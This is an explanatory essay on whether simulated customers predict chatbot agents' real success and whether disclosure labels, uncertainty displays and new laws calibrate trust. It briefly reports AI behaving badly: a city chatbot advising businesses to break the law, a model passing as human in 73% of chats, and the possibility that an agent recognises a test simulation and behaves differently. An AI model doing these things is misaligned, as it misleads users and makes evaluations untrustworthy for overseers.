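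It would be convenient if the simulators that behaved most like people also predicted the agent's success best, but they generally didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the human groups had with each other, even though it scored only 26.4 for communication style and 60.3 on the index. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index and had an error of 0.172. Across all 31 simulators, the correlation between the average of the four behaviour scores and the calibration error is only about −0.15. (A strong negative correlation would mean that more lifelike simulators made smaller errors.)

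That doesn't show behaviour is irrelevant. Most of the calibration errors lie in a narrow range and are uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03, which leaves little variation to explain. The behaviour scores also mix features that should affect the agent's task with some that probably don't. For example, communication style includes how often a customer uses dashes, which seems unlikely to help or hinder a refund.

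A more capable model does not necessarily make a better simulated customer. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. A developer who switches to a newer, more fluent model may therefore find the simulated customer more impressive even though the test is no better.

Better instructions haven't reliably fixed the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might do more.

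### Differences between groups of users

Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. *Lost in Simulation*, by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others.

One experiment changed only the model that played the customer. Across tau-bench's 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. By making the same switch, a developer could therefore raise her agent's score by nearly nine points without improving the agent.

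The researchers then chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, usually about 40 per group, and each person attempted four tasks. On these 18 tasks, the agent had succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers. With participants aged 18 to 34, it did as follows:

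| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The simulated customers predicted success best for young Americans who spoke Standard American English. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialect groups was clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of the standard dialect and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited White participants for the first group and Black participants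 for the second, so the gap may reflect differences other than dialect.

For American participants as a whole, the simulation was wrong in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts. Some of the first error would probably appear even if the researchers repeated the simulation, because they picked tasks on which the agent had failed five times in a row, and an agent with a 30% chance of success will do that about one time in six. This selection can't explain the second error, but each level of simulated success contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

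The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer working from simulations might spend time correcting the agent's actions when it needed to get better at handling vague or mistaken requests. Some of the human errors may come from the study itself, since someone paid to exchange an imaginary keyboard may read the instructions less carefully than someone who wants a new keyboard.

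Adjusting the simulated customer improved calibration for some groups and worsened it for others. When the researchers told it to be less polite, calibration improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a local name and city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, made almost no difference for Nigeria, and increased the error for Kenya by 8.6 points. A name and city evidently don't give a model enough information to predict how a customer would talk to a shop's chatbot.

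### Customers with their own money

The people in both studies were also playing roles. They pursued goals that the researchers had given them, so they had no refund to lose and no reason to decide halfway through to keep the water bottle instead of returning it. A simulator that matches their behaviour therefore might not match that of real customers.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. At several points in a sample of the conversations, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

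Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The parent seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, when a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The error was largest just after a sales pitch, when the parent seemed to be considering a purchase in 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones. A company that tested its sales agent this way could easily conclude that customers like sales pitches.

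Chen then told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. On average, they now seemed barely more interested than the real parents, but they still seemed too interested when the real parent never bought, and now seemed too reluctant when the real parent did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too harsh, because even an ideal simulator would show this pattern. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far. Fifty are about to write "Busy" and never buy, and the other fifty are about to ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, because it can't distinguish the two groups. Its replies would look more interested than the real messages from parents who never bought, and more reluctant than those from parents who did. The simple instruction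 may therefore have worked better than Chen thinks. The original excess of interest is still good evidence that simulated customers are too willing by default, at least in this one service.

### Models trained to speak like users

Developers can train a model on what real users have written instead of asking an assistant to act like a customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained their model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's next message rather than the assistant's, given a general description of what the user wanted. The model also learned when to end a conversation.

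UserLM-8b behaved more like a user than GPT-4o did. When an assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for it, UserLM-8b avoided answering 94% of the time. GPT-4o, playing the same user, did so only 39% of the time and otherwise answered as an assistant would. Software that detects AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. Even if the simulated user reacts realistically, the tested agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently in it, which would make its score a poorer guide to its success with real users.

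Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. It may well be, since an assistant should do worse with vague and changing requests than with a clear description.

However, nobody gave these tasks to people under the same conditions, so we don't know which score was closer to the truth. In 43.8% of its conversations, UserLM-8b also added demands that were not part of the original task, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users add demands too, but a simulator that did so too often would make the assistant look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues later tried UserLM-8b on tau-bench, where it scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.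 The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. The researchers attribute this to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complicated instructions.

Its successor, UserLM-2.0, is better at staying on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that the model covered 88.0% of what it was supposed to communicate, and that 71.8% of its conversations passed a test of naturalness. No other simulator in the comparison did better on either measure, but real conversations scored 96% and 100%. UserLM-2.0 is also small, and a hundred valid conversations cost about $0.11, compared with $205.20 using GPT-5.6 Sol.

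The best evidence that such training helps comes from an experiment with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two assistants, one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users and the other with a model that merely played a user. When people used them, the first assistant beat the second 57.3% of the time, with a margin of 3.8 points. The experiment tested a way to train assistants, not a way to predict their scores. But if practice with the learned simulator carried over better to people, that simulator probably resembled them better in ways that mattered.

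Research on search engines suggests that some kinds of realism matter more than others. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared several measures of a simulated searcher's realism with how reliably the simulator ranked search systems. Simulators that clicked about as far down the results as people do tended to rank the systems more reliably. The mismatch in click depth had a correlation of −0.43 with reliability. A classifier's general realism score had almost no correlation with reliability in the pooled data (0.09), though the correlation was 0.51 in one dataset.

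This suggests that realistic behaviour can make a simulation a better guide, the opposite of what naive realism would lead one to expect. The likely danger is a simulated customer that writes fluently but reacts too helpfully, much like the convincing simulator that responded wrongly when Flight 587's first officer trained in it. But these studies tested the simulators and did not measure how much developers trusted them. It is still unknown whether a fluent simulated customer makes developers more confident in their scores than a clumsy one would.

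### Comparing one agent with another

Zhou and colleagues still think simulators are valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. A developer often needs to know only whether this week's version of her agent is better than last week's, not the exact percentage of customers it will succeed with. If the simulated customers make both versions look 14 percentage points better than they are, the comparison will still be right.

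Simulation also lets her repeat a test many times. If an agent succeeds on about 70% of 165 tasks, a single run has a margin of error of about seven points, so she would miss most small improvements. She can repeat the run overnight with simulated customers, but with human customers she would need to recruit hundreds more people.

The comparison can pick the wrong agent if the simulation overstates one agent's success more than the other's. For example, with simulated customers who explain everything, an agent that acts on the first message might succeed 80% of the time, and one that asks more questions 76%. With real customers who leave things out, the figures might be 60% and 66%. (These numbers are invented.) The developer would choose the wrong agent, even though she had tested both with the same instructions, tasks and simulated customers. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive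 Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging a simulator by whether it ranks agents in the same order as a reference ranking, such as one based on human comparisons.

By that standard, some simulators do very well on average. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users' overall ratings of language models correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with those of 497 people. The simulations were less accurate for individuals: a person's own repeated judgements better predicted how that person would rank the models. These users were also stating which models they preferred, which may be easier to simulate than a long conversation about a lost parcel.

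The best evidence from a working business comes from Nubank, a Brazilian bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the bank's card-delivery agent, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations per version. The simulator, Snowglobe, ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, though, a random ordering would match the real ranking at least as well one time in six.

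A simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer without Snowglobe's planning, did much worse. It put the version that had done best with real customers in last place, so being able to write a convincing customer was evidently not enough to predict success with real ones.

Snowglobe's simulated customers were not especially lifelike either. They wrote at least 200 words in 14.9% of conversations, whereas real customers did so in 0.1%. Seven experts who read a mixture of real and simulated transcripts correctly identified 70% of the simulated ones. The simulator still got the best and worst versions right, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that style and predictive value don't necessarily go together.

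The bank then used simulation to develop a broader card agent and tested it against the old one on real customers. The share who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a customer-satisfaction score rose by 36.69 points. These large gains are weak evidence about the simulator because the new agent could also handle more kinds of request. A later test is more informative. The bank tried 29 configurations of the agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one that left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model. It then refined the prompt further and tested the agent on real customers. The share who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 points, and satisfaction did not detectably change.

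Even so, Alcobaça and colleagues did not test the rejected versions with real customers, so we can't tell whether the simulator rejected any good ones. Two of the authors also work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. The bank did well to treat the simulation as a first filter and let real customers decide.

Zhou and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks. Researchers would test many agents on simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and check whether the ranking holds. An agent's score from around 100 human conversations would have a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to detect inflation as large as the 14 points in their study, but not to tell which of two similar agents is better.

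## Does disclosure put trust right?

A developer knows that her test customers are simulated, but people who phone the agent after its release may not know that they are talking to a machine. Some lawmakers and researchers object to this concealment, not to the imitation itself. On their view, a company may make its agent as lifelike as it wants, as long as it tells people that the agent is a machine.

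Telling people that they are dealing with a machine corrects the mistake of taking it for a person. But it can also make them trust a good machine too little, and it doesn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It does even less for operators, who already know the system is a machine.

### The case against concealment

A California Assembly committee's analysis of a 2025 bill argues that anyone who deals with a bot, in customer service or elsewhere, has a right to be told so, and that the bill would not ban bots.

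Disclosure can also help people calibrate their trust, because they judge an answer partly by its source. Suppose a caller asks an airline's machine whether she can change her ticket for free, believing she is speaking to an employee. She will assume that he can see her booking and would tell her if he were unsure. Those assumptions are reasonable about an employee but may be false of the machine. If she knew she was talking to software, she could draw on what she knows about software instead.

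Concealment also makes it harder for the caller to learn from the machine's mistakes. If the answer turns out to be wrong, she will probably blame a careless employee and hope for a better one next time. But her next call may reach the same system, and her trust in it won't have fallen because she doesn't know she has used it.

People may also object to being deceived, even if every answer they get is right. That objection could justify banning machines from posing as human, whatever the ban's effect on calibration.

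People can sometimes calibrate their trust in something even when they have misidentified it. Someone who phones the same helpline every week can learn how often its answers are right without knowing who or what gives them. When Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers, whether people believed their adviser was human or AI had no detectable effect on whether they changed their answers. Correctly identifying a machine isn't enough to calibrate trust, either. ELIZA's users knew it was a program but still credited it with understanding.

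People can still mistake a machine for a person. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then pick the person. When the model was GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human persona, participants chose it as the person 73% of the time.

Operators seldom mistake an imitation for the real thing, but a company can conceal other things from them. The pilots in American Airlines' training programme knew that they were in a simulator, but not that its software had disabled their controls. Likewise, an instructor who uses a simulated patient might benefit more from learning that it never misunderstands a question than from being told that it is artificial.

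### Sales calls, cooperation and anger

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known experiment on disclosure to customers. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a highly scripted sales call about a loan. The caller was an experienced salesperson, an inexperienced one or a voice chatbot. Some chatbots announced at the start that they were machines, while others did so later or not at all.

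Customers bought from the undisclosed chatbots about as often as from experienced salespeople, and four times as often as from inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers were curter with the disclosed chatbots and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the chatbots were just as capable. The effect was weaker when disclosure came later, and among customers who had used AI before.

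Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines. That may be right, but sales figures can't show whether customers' trust became better or worse calibrated. The chatbot was good at selling loans, but a customer who turned one down may still have made the right decision. Many people also hang up on automated sales calls because they don't want a machine to sell them anything, however competent they think it is.

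*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gives clearer evidence of too little trust. Nearly 700 people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each person played with either a human or a bot, and the researchers told them the truth or lied about which it was.

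Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate when those partners thought the bots were human, but they lost this advantage when they were truthfully labelled as bots. The players did not get over their initial bias, even though they could see that the bot was cooperating. This counts against the view that people soon come to trust a machine that performs well, because the label kept them from using good evidence about their partner.

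*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examines disappointment with human-like chatbots, using four experiments and records from an international telecommunications company. When customers were already angry at the start of a conversation, a human-like chatbot left them less satisfied than a plain one did. They also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way.

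Crolic and colleagues argue that human-like features raised expectations that the chatbot then failed to meet. An angry customer can know that she is using software and still expect too much of it because it has a name and a face, so disclosure alone would not solve the problem. The researchers suggested using plainer chatbots for complaints, or playing down what a human-like one can do.

### Labels since 2025

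The chatbots in these older experiments were much less capable than today's, and people have since become used to language models. Newer experiments suggest that a penalty for disclosure persists in some situations but not others.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that admitted to using AI in their work, such as professors, analysts and investment funds. They were consistently trusted less than those who didn't disclose it. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, which was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so a company that conceals its chatbot takes a risk if customers are likely to find out.

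These experiments measured trust in whoever used the AI, which may differ from trust in a machine that talks to people directly. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a situation closer to that of a chatbot comforting a customer. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by a language model. They found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

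That preference may not be a mistake. Someone who wants sympathy may want another person to care about her, and a machine that writes the same words may not give her that. A customer who only wants to know when her parcel will arrive has less reason to mind.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), labels saying whether an AI or a human wrote a message did not significantly change how far it moved people's views or how accurate they thought it was. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and almost 95% of those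 who saw a label believed it.

The older finding that people rate a machine lower once they know it is one still holds in some cases, but not all. None of the three newer papers repeats Luo and colleagues' sales calls with a modern voice agent, so it would be unwise to tell a company today that disclosure will cut its sales by 80%. Companies also shouldn't assume that reading a label will make customers more careful with what the machine tells them.

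### What a label changes

A label telling people that what they took for a person is a machine can change how readily they follow it, but gives them no new information about any particular answer. In signal detection theory, it can move the threshold for accepting an answer, *c*, but there is little reason to expect it to improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, *d′*.

In an invented example, a customer gets 100 answers from an AI agent that she takes for a person. She follows 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. A label saying the agent is an AI makes her more cautious about all the answers, whereas a different system marks the ones most likely to be wrong.

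| | No label | "This is an AI" | Doubtful answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Wrong answers followed | 70% | 47% | 40% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Appropriate decisions if 80 answers are right | 78 | 71 | 82 |
| Appropriate decisions if 40 answers are right | 54 | 62 | 71 |

If 80 of the 100 answers are right, the operator makes seven fewer appropriate decisions with the label, because she now rejects many good answers. If only 40 are right, she makes eight more. At these rates, the label improves her decisions only when the agent is right less than about 61% of the time. Marking the doubtful answers helps her in both cases because she can see which ones to be careful with.

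The same label therefore helps most with the worst systems. A company with an excellent agent might fairly complain that customers will distrust the agent for no good reason. The company could respond by publishing how often the agent is right, but not by pretending the agent is a person.

A label could help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows that language models can state falsehoods fluently might, on seeing the label, stop treating fluency as a sign of knowledge and look more closely at the content. The labelling experiments above can't show whether this happens, because responses to right and wrong answers were not counted separately.

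### What the laws require

A 2018 California law made it illegal to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The law defined a bot as an automated online account, so it did not clearly cover a cloned voice on the phone.

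A new law, AB 1609, does cover telephone service. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers who live in California. Its main requirements are:

- **Identity:** a business must not represent a customer-service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human, in the medium the customer is using.
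- **Access to a person:** during business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a human agent. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day.
- **Waiting:** after that, the business must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour.

The 15 minutes is therefore a target, not a guarantee. "Commercially reasonable" measures designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

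AB 1609 also has large gaps. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointments and billing, although a wrong answer about care could do far more harm than one about a parcel. A separate California law already requires health providers to label AI-generated messages about patients' clinical information. AB 1609 doesn't specify when in a conversation disclosure must come. Since Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less when it came later, some companies will have a reason to delay it for as long as they think they can.

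New York City's proposal is stricter about timing. It would be a deceptive trade practice to use an automated customer-service system without telling consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a person, according to the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The rule would cover old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that systems would also have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information.

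Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI, by the first interaction at the latest. This doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

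| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from January 2027 | Proposed in October 2026 | Applies since August 2026 |
| Who has the duty | Very large businesses that use chatbots | Businesses that use automated customer service | Providers of the AI system |
| When to disclose | No time specified | At the start | By the first interaction |
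| Access to a person | Within 15 minutes or by appointment, in good faith | Required | Not required |
| Wrong answers | No rule | No repeated incorrect or irrelevant information | No rule |

All three measures rest partly on the view that concealment is wrong, but the American ones also respond to a different complaint. The California Senate committee's analysis opens with the remark that chatbots have spread "and everybody hates them", then describes customers who wait on hold, get scripted answers and can't get a problem solved. Most of these customers presumably know they are talking to a machine, and they want a person because it isn't helping them.

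Under this provision of the EU's AI Act, the provider is responsible for the system's design, but the company using it has no direct duty to check what its customers have understood. Article 14 is more relevant to operators. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An ordinary shop's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so its supervisor would not get this protection.

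### Stating the machine's limits

A company can tell people what its system does badly, as well as that it is a machine. New York City tried a general warning on its chatbot, which advised businesses about city rules, after reporters caught it telling them to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes how officials added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the bot would take. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

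The disclaimers told people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, and warned that some "may occasionally" be inaccurate or incomplete. A shop owner who asked whether she had to accept cash would have learned only that the answer might be wrong. She could have ignored the warning or stopped using the bot, but the warning would not have helped her tell which answers were wrong.

More specific warnings might work better. Ventura and colleagues tested one in their experiment on AI assessments of skin lesions. Everyone got a general introduction to the system. Some then saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

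The examples made little difference. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning about altered photographs inconsistently affected people's judgements of individual cases. The researchers compared people's trust in the predictions with six measures of the AI's performance, and the warning made a significant difference to calibration on three. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole.

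This is modest support for stating limits. The participants saw only finished predictions and could not rotate a photograph to see whether the result changed. A warning is probably more useful when people can act on it. A call-centre supervisor who learns that her AI agent often misreads refund requests involving two orders can check those calls and leave the rest alone. Her trust would then have what Lee and See call functional specificity, which a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not provide.

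Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw affected the calibration of their trust in the predictions much more than what they had been told beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction for about 3%. But this comparison exaggerates the importance of experience, because calibration was measured as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, and most of the performance measures depended on which cases the person saw. If everyone had rated every prediction 70 out of 100, some people would still have been better calibrated than others, only because they saw different cases.

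The ratings themselves give a fairer comparison. The set of cases people saw accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and the introduction they were given added about 5%. On these figures, both had small effects of about the same size.

### Showing uncertainty

The invented example assumed that a system could mark its doubtful answers accurately. In practice this is hard, and the marks can mislead people too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could also search the web or follow links. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no uncertainty information or one of three kinds:

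- **For the whole answer:** a bar showed a single uncertainty score.
- **For each step:** a diagram linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- **For each word:** red shading showed how unsure the model had been when it chose the word.

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, which a designer trying to encourage caution would not want. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

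The shading may have had this effect because people took unshaded words as confirmed. But the shading was based on the probability the model gave to each word, not the probability that the statement was true. A model can give a very high probability to the next word in a common misconception, and it can split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either would be correct.

The diagram may have satisfied people's wish to check. Reading its arguments on both sides could feel like investigating, even though the same model produced the answer and all of the arguments and scores. If the diagram kept a supervisor from looking up the company's policy, she would be worse off than without it.

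The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty displays can't work. The researchers deliberately left the scores as they were, even when the model was confidently wrong, because current methods behave that way. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences in results. With about 48 people in each group and very hard questions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

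Expressing doubt in words has had better results. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people answers to medical questions from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty", had a weaker effect.

This result suggests that human-like design doesn't always mislead. The more human phrasing worked better, perhaps because people already know what "I'm not sure" means. The result also supports Lee and See's suggestion that designers could use human-like cues to show how much trust an output deserves. But hedging helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. An agent that hedged every answer would just make people more reluctant to follow it.

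### Handing over to a person

If a machine can't solve a customer's problem, the most obvious remedy is to pass the customer to a person who can, and customers seem to want this. The California committee's analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. People don't always do what they say they would, but AB 1609 will soon let many Californians make that choice.

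Under AB 1609, however, the customer has to ask for the transfer. If the chatbot keeps offering her the wrong menu, she will probably ask. If it confidently but wrongly tells her she has missed the refund deadline, she may accept the answer and end the conversation. A right to reach a person therefore helps with failures that customers notice, but much less with plausible wrong answers, which are the main danger of overtrust.

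Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, reports that the city's proposal would require a quick connection to a person when a chatbot can't fulfil a request. That would put more of the responsibility on the business. But the system or its supervisor would still have to detect the failure, and an agent that wrongly rejects a refund records the request as dealt with.

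The person who takes over also needs to be able to help. While AB 1609 was still a bill, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support, but doesn't require that person to have authority to fix problems. A company could probably comply by connecting callers to someone who can only repeat the same policy.

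Companies' incentives also matter. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handover into their products. It also reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, which makes handover cheaper for the businesses that use it, but Zendesk still earns more when its AI finishes the conversation. Many companies also count a conversation as a success if it stays with the AI, as Nubank did when it measured how many customers finished without asking for a human.

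New York City's proposal would make companies keep better records. They would have to count how many interactions involved customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a post on Markus Brinsa's blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. Some customers would return with a new question, others because the first answer was wrong. Brinsa points out that the required logs would not show whether a person then solved the problem.

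A record of which of the agent's answers were followed by another call the next day could help operators more than a disclosure label would. It would give a supervisor at least a rough idea of where the agent fails.

All this costs money, and Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer quoted in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy 2026), expects companies to keep automating but save less. If they try to keep the savings by giving each supervisor more calls, customers will reach people who have less time to notice the machine's mistakes.
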